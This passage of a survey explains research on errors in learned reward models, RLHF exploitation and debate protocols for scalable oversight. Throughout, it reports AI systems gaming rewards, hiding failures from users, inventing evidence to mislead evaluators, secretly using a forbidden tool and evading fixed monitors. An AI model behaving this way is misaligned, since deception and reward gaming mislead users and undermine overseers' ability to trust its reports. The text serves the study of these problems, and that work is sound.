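Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees low regret, but the accuracy required depends on the data. For any fixed average error above zero, there are datasets on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to high regret. For instance, being completely wrong about a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of the data barely affects a reward model's average error, but training can then turn that behaviour into most of what the AI does. The paper also found that similar problems persist with the usual penalties for drift.

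The earlier bound for raters who favour length held because they never overrated an answer by more than 0.5. If 1% of scores can be wrong by any amount, there is no such bound.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming that the reward an AI observes is always close to the true reward, but noticed that all their examples violated this assumption. In one, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. It received a high observed reward for this, although the true reward was zero.

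They therefore assumed that corruption is rare but can be any size. They proved that if anything may be corrupt, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible. The proof pairs each world with another in which good and bad situations are swapped and the corruption hides the difference. The AI observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

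Limiting the number of corrupt situations is not enough to fix this. Everitt and colleagues showed that an AI that knows some rewards may be corrupt, and tries to allow for this, can still come close to the maximum regret, even where high true rewards are common and the AI can never get stuck.

One way to correct for human error might be to model it. For example, someone who knows that people are short-sighted could infer what they want in the long run from what they choose now. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate such a model has to be when an AI infers rewards from people's actions. The same issue arises with ratings.

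Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, the inferred reward can be very wrong even if a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation. The squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. To prove this, they altered the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, which would be a remarkable coincidence in practice.

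The second result rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not lead them to choose vanilla. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × (average gap between actual and predicted behaviour)

where c measures how strongly behaviour responds to rewards. Halving the gap halves the bound. The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, but in simulated grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small modelling errors did not lead to large errors in the reward. The landing-game tests included data from real people.

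The kind of mistake the model makes also matters. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a short-sighted person as someone who only makes random slips led to very poor inferences. Recognising that the person was short-sighted, but misjudging by how much, was often good enough.

### When a penalty for drifting helps

The usual penalty for drift is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made an answer, averaged over the answers the trained AI gives. If the AI now gives only answers that used to make up 1% of its output, each has become 100 times as likely on average, and the drift is ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

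In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) divided an answer's score into true quality and error. They found that the penalty's effect depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above x falls at least as fast as some exponential, whereas in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly than any exponential.

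Suppose an AI raises its average score by 10 purely by exploiting errors. It could exploit an error of 100 one time in ten, or an error of a million one time in 100,000. The table shows the drift this requires under one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed distribution.

| Size of error (x) | How often the AI exploits it | Drift if P(error > x) = 1/x³ | Drift if P(error > x) = e^−x |
|---|---|---|---|
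| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the errors have heavy tails, the AI can earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no drift, while its answers are on average no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the errors have light tails, cheating by this amount always requires a drift of about 10. If they are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty enough can raise true quality to any level.

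They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a drift of more than 13. This is reassuring about large errors in those models, but the errors are probably not independent of quality. For instance, confident writing can impress raters whether it is right or wrong.

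Capping the score rules out unlimited gains from huge errors, but a steady bias can still do a lot of damage below the cap. Suppose again that raters wrongly give top marks to 1% of an AI's original answers. By the definition of drift, a drift of 0.1 can raise the share of these wrongly rated answers to 8%, and a drift of 1 can raise it to 36%. At 4.6, every answer can be wrongly rated. Even if only one in a million of the original answers was wrongly rated, a drift of 1 can raise the share to nearly one in ten. These are the worst cases that each limit on drift allows, and training may not reach them, but a limit loose enough to allow useful changes in behaviour may also allow these increases.

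### Raters who see only part of what happened

The simplest way to exploit raters is to control what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that installs software while its user reads the log. If an installation fails, the AI can hide the error message. The user then sees nothing about that program and has to guess whether the AI hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the user rarely suspects a hidden failure, hiding errors earns better ratings than showing them, and RLHF teaches the AI to hide them, even though the user may be reasoning sensibly from the log.

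Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees some observations, forms beliefs about what happened, and rates the AI by the reward expected under those beliefs. Standard RLHF then trains the AI to look good to this rater. The researchers prove that if the resulting behaviour falls short of the best possible, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes the rater overrate it more than they would overrate the best behaviour. In overjustification, the AI gives up true reward to stop the rater underrating it, for example by filling the log with details that the user would prefer not to read.

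If behaviour A is truly worth 3 more than behaviour B, but a rater scores B at least as high, the rater's errors must favour B by at least 3.

Even if we know exactly what raters believe, we can't always infer the true reward from their ratings. For example, if an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so we can't learn from the ratings how much the user minds that setting. For cases where the ratings do determine the true reward, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred reward.

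Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF misleads real people. They trained two seven-billion-parameter language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models in turn, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare AIs. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

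They then hired 35 people for the reading task and ten students for the programming task. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and did not know whether the model had produced it before or after RLHF. Approval rose in all three setups, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
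|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first setup, evaluators choosing between two options ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF than before. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests.

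When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem. They studied small models, two tasks and hurried evaluators, so the numbers may not carry over to other settings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found similar effects. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

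In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AIs a search task and a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Training rewarded only the visible outcome. Three AIs used the tool on fewer than 1% of questions before training and on nearly all of them afterwards. On 5% to 15% of questions, they also passed off the tool's answers as the result of an ordinary search.

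### What could limit the damage

The reward model's scores may differ from the raters' judgements, and those judgements may be wrong. Most standard remedies address the first problem.

Chen and colleagues built one remedy into their method for corrupted ratings: caution about unfamiliar answers, which helps because the reward model's high scores for such answers are often mistaken. A second version of the method uses another remedy, collecting fresh ratings during training. Raters judge the current AI's answers, and the AI gets a bonus for trying unfamiliar ones, so raters see new tricks soon after they appear.

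These remedies would probably have dealt with "pls halp", which no rater liked, but they would do much less about invented statistics that raters find convincing. Such answers may be common in the data, so a conservative method would not penalise them, and raters would make the same mistake again in fresh ratings.

Limiting optimisation helps with both gaps, since it does not depend on knowing where the errors are. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, in which an AI picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 10% of its options instead of taking the best one. This makes any option at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the AI picked at random from all of them. If raters wrongly give top marks to 1% of options, those options make up at most 10% of the AI's choices, however badly the raters misjudged them. However, the AI also misses most of the very best options.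 The method works best when good options greatly outnumber overrated ones.

Developers can penalise a known bias directly, as they do with response length. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from making an AI more sycophantic. Applying this penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and an AI trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

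Correcting a bias that nobody has identified requires information the raters did not have. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for ratings after people have seen a simulation of an answer's consequences. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what the raters saw, so that it does not learn to reward failures they never knew about. The trained reward model could then, in theory, score the full record.

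Li, Liu and colleagues trained a second AI, called a monitor, to read the full record and point out deception. A third AI, the verifier, checks each accusation and penalises the first AI if the accusation holds up. Monitors that stayed fixed during training worked poorly. With one type, the AIs still used the forbidden tool on 37% to 100% of questions, because they found wording that got past the monitor, and training reinforced it. When the monitor kept learning too, use of the tool fell to almost zero. This also worked when the monitor was much smaller than the AI it watched.

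The verifier's scores can be slightly wrong without making dishonesty worthwhile. It gives the monitor c points for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly finding none, and −c for a false accusation or a miss. If its scores can be wrong by up to ε, an honest report that nothing is wrong could score as low as −ε, and a false accusation as high as −c + ε. The honest report is still sure to score higher if ε is less than c/2. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that when ε is below c/2 and penalties are large enough to outweigh the gains from deception, neither the AI nor the monitor can gain by being dishonest.

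They also measured the error of six versions of the verifier. With the four whose error was below c/2, the AI used the forbidden tool on fewer than 0.5% of questions. With the other two, it used the tool on more than 99%. None of the six had an error between 0.49c and 1.01c, so the experiment does not show where in that range the protection fails.

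## What does debate require of a judge whose answers vary?

In RLHF, people rate whole answers, whereas in debate they settle only the last point that two AIs still dispute. Debate therefore takes far fewer human judgments, but each one has more influence on the outcome, so it matters a great deal if people answer the same question differently.

### The game and its ideal judge

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs, Alice and Bob, may give the same answer or different ones, and the judge picks whichever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train both AIs by having them play each other many times.

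Suppose someone asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins, and the judge never has to compare the beaches or the weather. A full answer would cover every argument and counterargument, which branch like the possible moves in a game of Go. But if both AIs choose their best arguments, the one line of argument they follow is evidence of how the others would have ended.

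Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The judge in their theorem is a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI proposes an answer for the judge to check, the two together can solve the problems in NP. Each further turn lets debate solve problems one level higher in this hierarchy of classes. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time.

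For example, suppose Alice lies about how many primes there are below a billion. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

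If the judge erred at random on 10% of these checks, Alice's lie would succeed in about 10% of debates, and repeating the debate would expose it. But if the judge always mistakes one particular number for a prime, Alice can claim one prime too many and, at every split, count the extra one in the part that contains that number. Bob can't win, even though the judge is right about every other number below a billion.

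### How good do judges have to be?

Irving and colleagues worry that human judges might show belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. One AI's refutation may rest on a premise that both AIs accept but the judge rejects, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may never return to that premise. Judges may also have to check a step in a proof without knowing what its terms mean, or combine several pieces of evidence without a simple rule for doing so. The researchers would accept an honest admission that a question is too hard, but warn that "successful lies could be disastrous".

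Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. If judges are biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, debate can make their verdicts better than they would have been without help. If they welcome whatever confirms the bias, the AIs learn to supply it, and the verdicts get worse. Irving and Askell's intuition is therefore that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. They note that the range in between could be wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested AI judges on code and logic in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that debate helped judges above a certain level of capability.

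### Checking a procedure that involves chance

Suppose a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Even capable judges will disagree about some of the studies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses this example to introduce a stochastic oracle, a human oracle whose answers vary. Asking it a question is like picking a person at random and asking them. Two honest runs of the review can therefore come out differently, so there is no single correct record.

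This is a problem for the original form of debate, as Irving and colleagues had noticed. Alice could claim that a fair coin landed heads 100 times in a row. Each flip is plausible, so Bob can't point to a false step, but honest flipping would almost never produce that result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve the problem with doubly-efficient debate. It is efficient for an honest AI, which has to do little more work than the task itself requires, whereas the 2018 theorem allowed both AIs unlimited computation. It is also efficient for the human judge, because the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. For example, a developer could train an AI to draft long contracts while showing people only a fixed number of sentences from each one.

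If everyone always gave the same answers, the protocol would be simple. Alice would write out every step, Bob would point to a mistake, and the judge would check that one step. When answers vary, Alice claims that the procedure would usually end in a yes, Bob disputes this, and they go through it one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes at this step, given the earlier answers. For instance, Alice might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
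2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part, so 0.83 and 0.45 give 0.28.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer at this step is yes. Here 0.28 is below 0.75, so the record says that the study is flawed.
4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate to challenge it.
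5. If Bob stops the debate, the verifier, which is the set of rules for deciding the winner, puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the stated probability, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

The two random numbers prevent Alice from inventing a lucky run, because their sum is random as long as at least one of the AIs picks its number at random.

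During training, both AIs predict how people would answer, and developers need real answers only when Bob objects. Once the AI is in use, nobody has to answer, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob finds a flaw.

### Small errors in many steps

A poll can't measure opinion exactly, so the verifier has to let Alice be slightly wrong. A small error is harmless in a single step, but a procedure may have thousands of steps, and errors of size 1/T in each of T steps can add up to a different verdict.

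Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if nobody objects. If one person in 1,000 would object at each step, the chance of a yes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If Alice claims that nobody would ever object, a yes becomes certain, even though each of her claims is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by limiting how sensitive the procedure can be. They call a procedure M K-Lipschitz if, for every input and every alternative way O′ that people might have answered,

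|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × (largest gap between O and O′ on any one question)

Here O is how people actually answer, and the gap on a question is the difference in the probability of a yes. If K is 2 and no question's probability of a yes shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability that the procedure returns yes shifts by less than two points. Every procedure meets the condition for some K, since K never needs to be larger than roughly the number of steps. But a large K makes the debate require more resources.

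In the 2024 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast reporting a survey's average answer with reporting whether the number of people who said yes is odd. If the survey covers 1,000 people and each answer has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the average barely moves, but the odd-or-even result changes about 43% of the time. They argue that asking for such a fragile result is almost meaningless, because any estimate of what people think will contain small errors.

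K also depends on how divided people are. If a procedure takes the majority view of 101 randomly chosen people on one question, K is about 2 when 90% of the public would say yes, but about 7 when only 55% would. Contested questions therefore take more work to debate, even under the same procedure.

### The theorem and its price

Theorem 6.2, the main result about varying answers, applies to a K-Lipschitz procedure of T steps that reaches the right conclusion more than two thirds of the time when real people supply the answers. If the right conclusion is yes, an honest Alice gets the verifier to say yes at least 60% of the time (a completeness of 3/5). If it is no, an honest Bob keeps the verifier from saying yes more than 40% of the time (a soundness of 2/5). Both bounds hold whatever the dishonest AI does, even if it has unlimited computing power.

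The number of human answers grows with K² and does not depend on T. The honest AI's work grows with K²T log T. A single debate has a success rate of only 60%, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

In the proof, a number d, set at 150K, determines how much error each participant is allowed. An honest Alice estimates every probability to within 1/(8d). The verifier's poll is usually at least as accurate, so the two figures differ by less than 1/(4d), the gap at which Alice would lose. An honest Bob objects when Alice's figure differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d). If Alice is off by 3/(4d) or more at any step, Bob will almost certainly object and win.

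A dishonest Alice may still make smaller errors at every step without being caught. The effect is the same as running the procedure on a slightly different public, whose answers differ from the real ones by less than 1/d. By the K-Lipschitz condition, this changes the chance of a yes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. The rest of the drop from two thirds to three fifths allows for unlucky samples.

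The verifier collects 192d² ln 100 human answers to settle one challenge. When K = 1, d is 150, so each challenge takes about 19.9 million answers.

| K | Error at which Alice loses (percentage points) | Accuracy an honest Alice needs (percentage points) | Human answers per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 19.9 million |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 79.6 million |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.0 billion |

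The figures are the same whether the procedure has a thousand steps or a trillion. But even at K = 1, a challenged debate uses fewer human answers than the procedure only if running the procedure once takes more than about 20 million answers.

A more careful proof could reduce the number of answers needed. For example, Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, gives the same accuracy with about 3.3 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean proof uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness but measures the participants' work only by how many questions they ask the oracle.

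Debate requires much less reading from a judge who never varies or errs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a judge can settle a debate about a circuit of s logic gates by reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

The theorem also has requirements that more money would not easily satisfy. An honest AI must predict public opinion to within a tenth of a percentage point at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether less accurate predictions would be enough. The human answers must also be independent. If a developer collected 20 million answers by asking the same 1,000 people repeatedly, the result would reflect those people's views. A sample of that size has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, more than nine times the error at which Alice loses.

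Finally, people must be able to check every step of the argument, given enough time, and the argument can't be exponentially long. Without this limit, a dishonest AI might make an argument whose flaw an honest opponent could not find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem.

### When most people are wrong

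In the theorem, the standard of truth is the distribution of human answers. If 75% of people would wrongly find a flaw in a sound study, Alice survives a challenge by predicting 75%. She would lose if she said the study was sound and put the probability of people finding a flaw near zero.

Debate does not remove random slips either. If people slip 10% of the time, the protocol checks what the procedure would conclude with people who slip that often. The procedure's designer has to make it robust to slips, for example by having it ask several people at each step and take the majority view.

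The K-Lipschitz condition gives some protection against a small bias. Suppose ideal judges' answers would lead the procedure to the right conclusion at least two thirds of the time. If the probability that a real person says yes is within δ of the ideal on every question, the procedure's chance of outputting yes changes by less than Kδ. Even with the losses already in the proof, the honest AI still wins more than half of its debates if Kδ is no more than 0.1. That allows a bias on every question, all in the same direction, of ten percentage points when K = 1 and one point when K = 10.

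This protection depends on the question on which people are least reliable. If ideal judges would all answer a certain question correctly, but nine in ten real people get it wrong, δ is 0.9 and the guarantee is lost, however rarely the question comes up. A dishonest AI may also be able to make it come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their theorem to debates in which Alice both proposes the plan and carries it out. In those debates, Alice could choose a plan that relies on people's mistaken answer.

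They acknowledge that the judge in any practical system is likely to be flawed, and their slides on the paper list debaters who exploit systematic human errors as a subject for future work. The paper leaves two versions of the problem open. In one, the judge may be wrong on any small set of questions. In the other, the judge errs on a random set of questions, but the wrong answers can be anything.

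## Can an argument be built so that a few wrong answers cannot decide it?

If dozens of studies show that a drug works, one flawed study makes little difference, but one flawed step can invalidate a long proof. Several recent protocols use this difference to check huge arguments with a manageable number of human answers, by requiring AIs to argue in a way that makes errors hard to hide. For debate, this is a weaker requirement than ensuring that a few wrong answers can't change the conclusion, and the distinction matters when judges are biased.

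### Flaws that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires an AI to write out every step of its argument, and the argument can be extremely long. The original debate game doesn't require this, but Bob has to know which branch contains the lie, as he did when Alice miscounted the primes. In harder cases, Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where.

For example, Alice might claim that a certain 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows both AIs that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice then divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. To find the false claim, Bob would have to find the factor, which takes vastly longer than running the test. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one with no factor, and Alice can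 divide that range into ten again. Narrowing the search to a single number takes about 300 rounds, so random choices would expose the lie about once in 10³⁰⁰ debates.

Researchers call an argument like this, with a flaw that neither side can locate, an obfuscated argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the problem after people had debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could choose subclaims that would each probably be true if the debater's answer was right, and would have about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such subclaims are all true is about one in a thousand. But neither debater knows which subclaims are false, so the opponent can only reply that each might be.

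A liar can make the same reply to an honest argument. The honest physics arguments also ran to dozens of steps, and an error in any one of many steps could undermine the whole argument. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a detail to side with the honest debater on the last step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters can vouch for an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". They believed that many important decisions have no such argument supporting them.

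### How delicate is an argument?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this robustness with a number ρ (rho). Consider one step of an argument, where a conclusion rests on several subclaims. The step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

This must hold for every ε, no matter how the errors are linked. A smaller ρ means a more stable step. The K-Lipschitz condition limits the sensitivity of a whole procedure, whereas ρ-stability applies to each step separately.

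In the earlier example, where a claim needs a majority of 99 studies and has 66, overturning it means discrediting 17. If someone picks a different 17 of the 66 at random each time, each study is attacked 17/66 of the time, or about 26%, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If two thirds of a very large number of studies support the claim, ρ is 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support it, discrediting one is enough, so each study is attacked only 2% of the time and ρ is 50.

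Bob can use the same number to judge how well a random check works. If Alice claims 66 supporting studies when there is really no majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the claim, so checking one at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If she claims 50, there may be only one false report, and a random check has a 2% chance of finding it.

Complexity theorists already knew ρ as fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. To calculate ρ, Bob gives every subclaim a weight so that each sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is ρ. If he then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, the probability that it belongs to any given sensitive block is at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66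 studies, each supporting study has a weight of 1/17 and the others have a weight of 0.

The weights can be uneven. Suppose a contract is valid if the signature is genuine and at least two of three witnesses are reliable, and Alice claims that the signature is genuine and all three witnesses are reliable. The signature gets a weight of 1 and each witness a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 2.5. Bob checks the signature 40% of the time and each witness 20% of the time. Whether the signature is forged or two witnesses are unreliable, he has a 40% chance of finding a false subclaim.

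The contract is more stable than the vote among 66 studies by this measure, even though a single forged signature invalidates it. The number of wrong answers needed to reverse a conclusion is a separate matter from ρ:

| What the conclusion rests on | ρ | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | Chance that one check finds a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subclaim | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A majority of 99 studies, when all 99 agree | 2.0 | 50 | At least 51% |
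| A majority of 99 studies, when 66 agree | 3.9 | 17 | At least 26% |
| A majority of 99 studies, when 50 agree | 50 | 1 | At least 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof | 99 | 1 | At least 1% |

A low ρ means that a lie is easy to find by checking, provided that the person who checks gets the answer right.

### Rewarding an honest estimate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice chooses which one to pursue. With d levels of subclaims, the debate goes as follows:

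1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with Bob's probability, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
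4. The protocol draws one combination and works out what it implies for the claim. If the result is higher than Bob's earlier probability and Alice had called that probability too low, she gains the difference, multiplied by the stakes for that round. If she had called it too high, she loses the same amount. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for that subclaim. The stakes start at 1/ρ^d and grow by a factor of ρ each round.
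6. At the bottom, a human judge's answer takes the place of the random draw. Alice has to supply the evidence for this last subclaim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to the dispute.

In the obfuscated argument about the 600-digit number, Bob says that the number is almost certainly not prime and that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She then has to pursue one range, which Bob calls 90% likely to be empty. If she says that 90% is too low, and a judge could check immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once in ten. That averages to zero, so she can expect to gain only if she knows where the factor is.

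Now suppose Alice is honest. She claims that most of 99 studies support a conclusion, and 66 do. There is one level of subclaims, and ρ is 4. Bob lies and puts the probability of her claim at zero, so she misses the first reward of 1/16. If he then rates the studies honestly, the draw shows a majority and she gains 1/4. To prevent this, he must describe at least 17 of the 66 studies as unsupportive in every combination. Even if he spreads these lies evenly, he gives each of the 66 about a 26% chance of being unsupportive. Alice picks one, says that Bob's probability that it supports the conclusion is too low, and gains 0.26 when the judge confirms that it does. Either way, Bob loses at least 1/4 to avoid losing 1/16.

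Delicate arguments don't have this protection. If Alice's claim rests on all 99 steps of a correct proof, Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He is then off by only about 1% on each step, so Alice earns about 0.01 in total, less than the 1/16 she would have earned if Bob were honest.

The theorem covers both honest and dishonest provers. If Alice can answer every subclaim and each step of her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is. And for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

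(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as one likes, at the price of a larger Bob. This limit doesn't depend on stability. True claims therefore need stability in order to win, but false claims lose without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in the July 2026 version. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, the probability of each answer given the answers before it. But Alice pursues one subclaim at a time, so her reward depends on the marginal probability, the overall probability that Bob gives to that subclaim. The two can lead to very different results when errors are linked. Suppose each of the 66 supporting studies has a 10% chance of being misjudged. If the errors are independent, the majority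 fails about once in 5,000 times. But Bob could also call a random 17 studies unsupportive 39% of the time and tell the truth otherwise. Each study would still have a 10% marginal chance of being misjudged, but the majority would fail 39% of the time. The corrected definition covers both independent and linked errors.

The theorem shows that training could work in principle, but its numbers are discouraging. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it guarantees that Alice will be right on more than 95% of questions if her argument is unstable on at most about 2.4 questions in a million and beyond her ability on at most about 2.4 in a million. The bound on Bob's size contains the factors q·2^(3q) and 1/η², where q is the number of subclaims per step. With five subclaims per step, these factors alone come to about 3 × 10¹⁶, although real AIs may need far less than a worst-case bound allows. A single step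 with 99 subclaims is infeasible. The proof constructs Bob by correcting his estimates against the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must together imply the claim. Bob then calculates the fractional block sensitivity of this step. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, he objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using the weights described above, and they continue with that one. At the final subclaim, Alice wins if her answer matches the human judge's.

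Bob can choose a subclaim at random, without knowing where the flaw is. If Alice's claim is false, at least one of her answers to the subclaims is also false, and Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at each level, so over d levels Alice loses the debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If her claim is true and she has a stable argument for it, she never loses. Developers can therefore run the debate many times and reject the claim if Alice loses even once.

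With ρ = 4 and five levels, a false claim loses at least one in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch it 99% of the time. By comparison, if every claim rests on 99 subclaims, the full argument has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, subclaims at the bottom. More debates are needed when the majority is weaker. If only 50 of the 99 subclaims hold at every step, ρ⁵ is about 312 million, and a false claim may lose only one debate in that many.

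This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate because it covers every question and makes honest play the best strategy for each AI, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would need to update Bob several times for every update to Alice. Under both protocols, however, an honest Alice must find a stable argument and be able to answer every subclaim in it that might come up.

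Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no question is repeated among the subclaims at the bottom. To be right with probability 1 − δ, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d human answers, where d is the number of levels. For 90% reliability with ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 820. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. Any method that uses fewer answers will rarely check some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed.

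A better protocol would have to use some structure in human judgment. Classical proof systems get much of their power from the inner workings of the computation they check. Doing the same with human judgment would be like reading the code that produces people's answers, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods could be adapted.

### Checking one AI without an opponent

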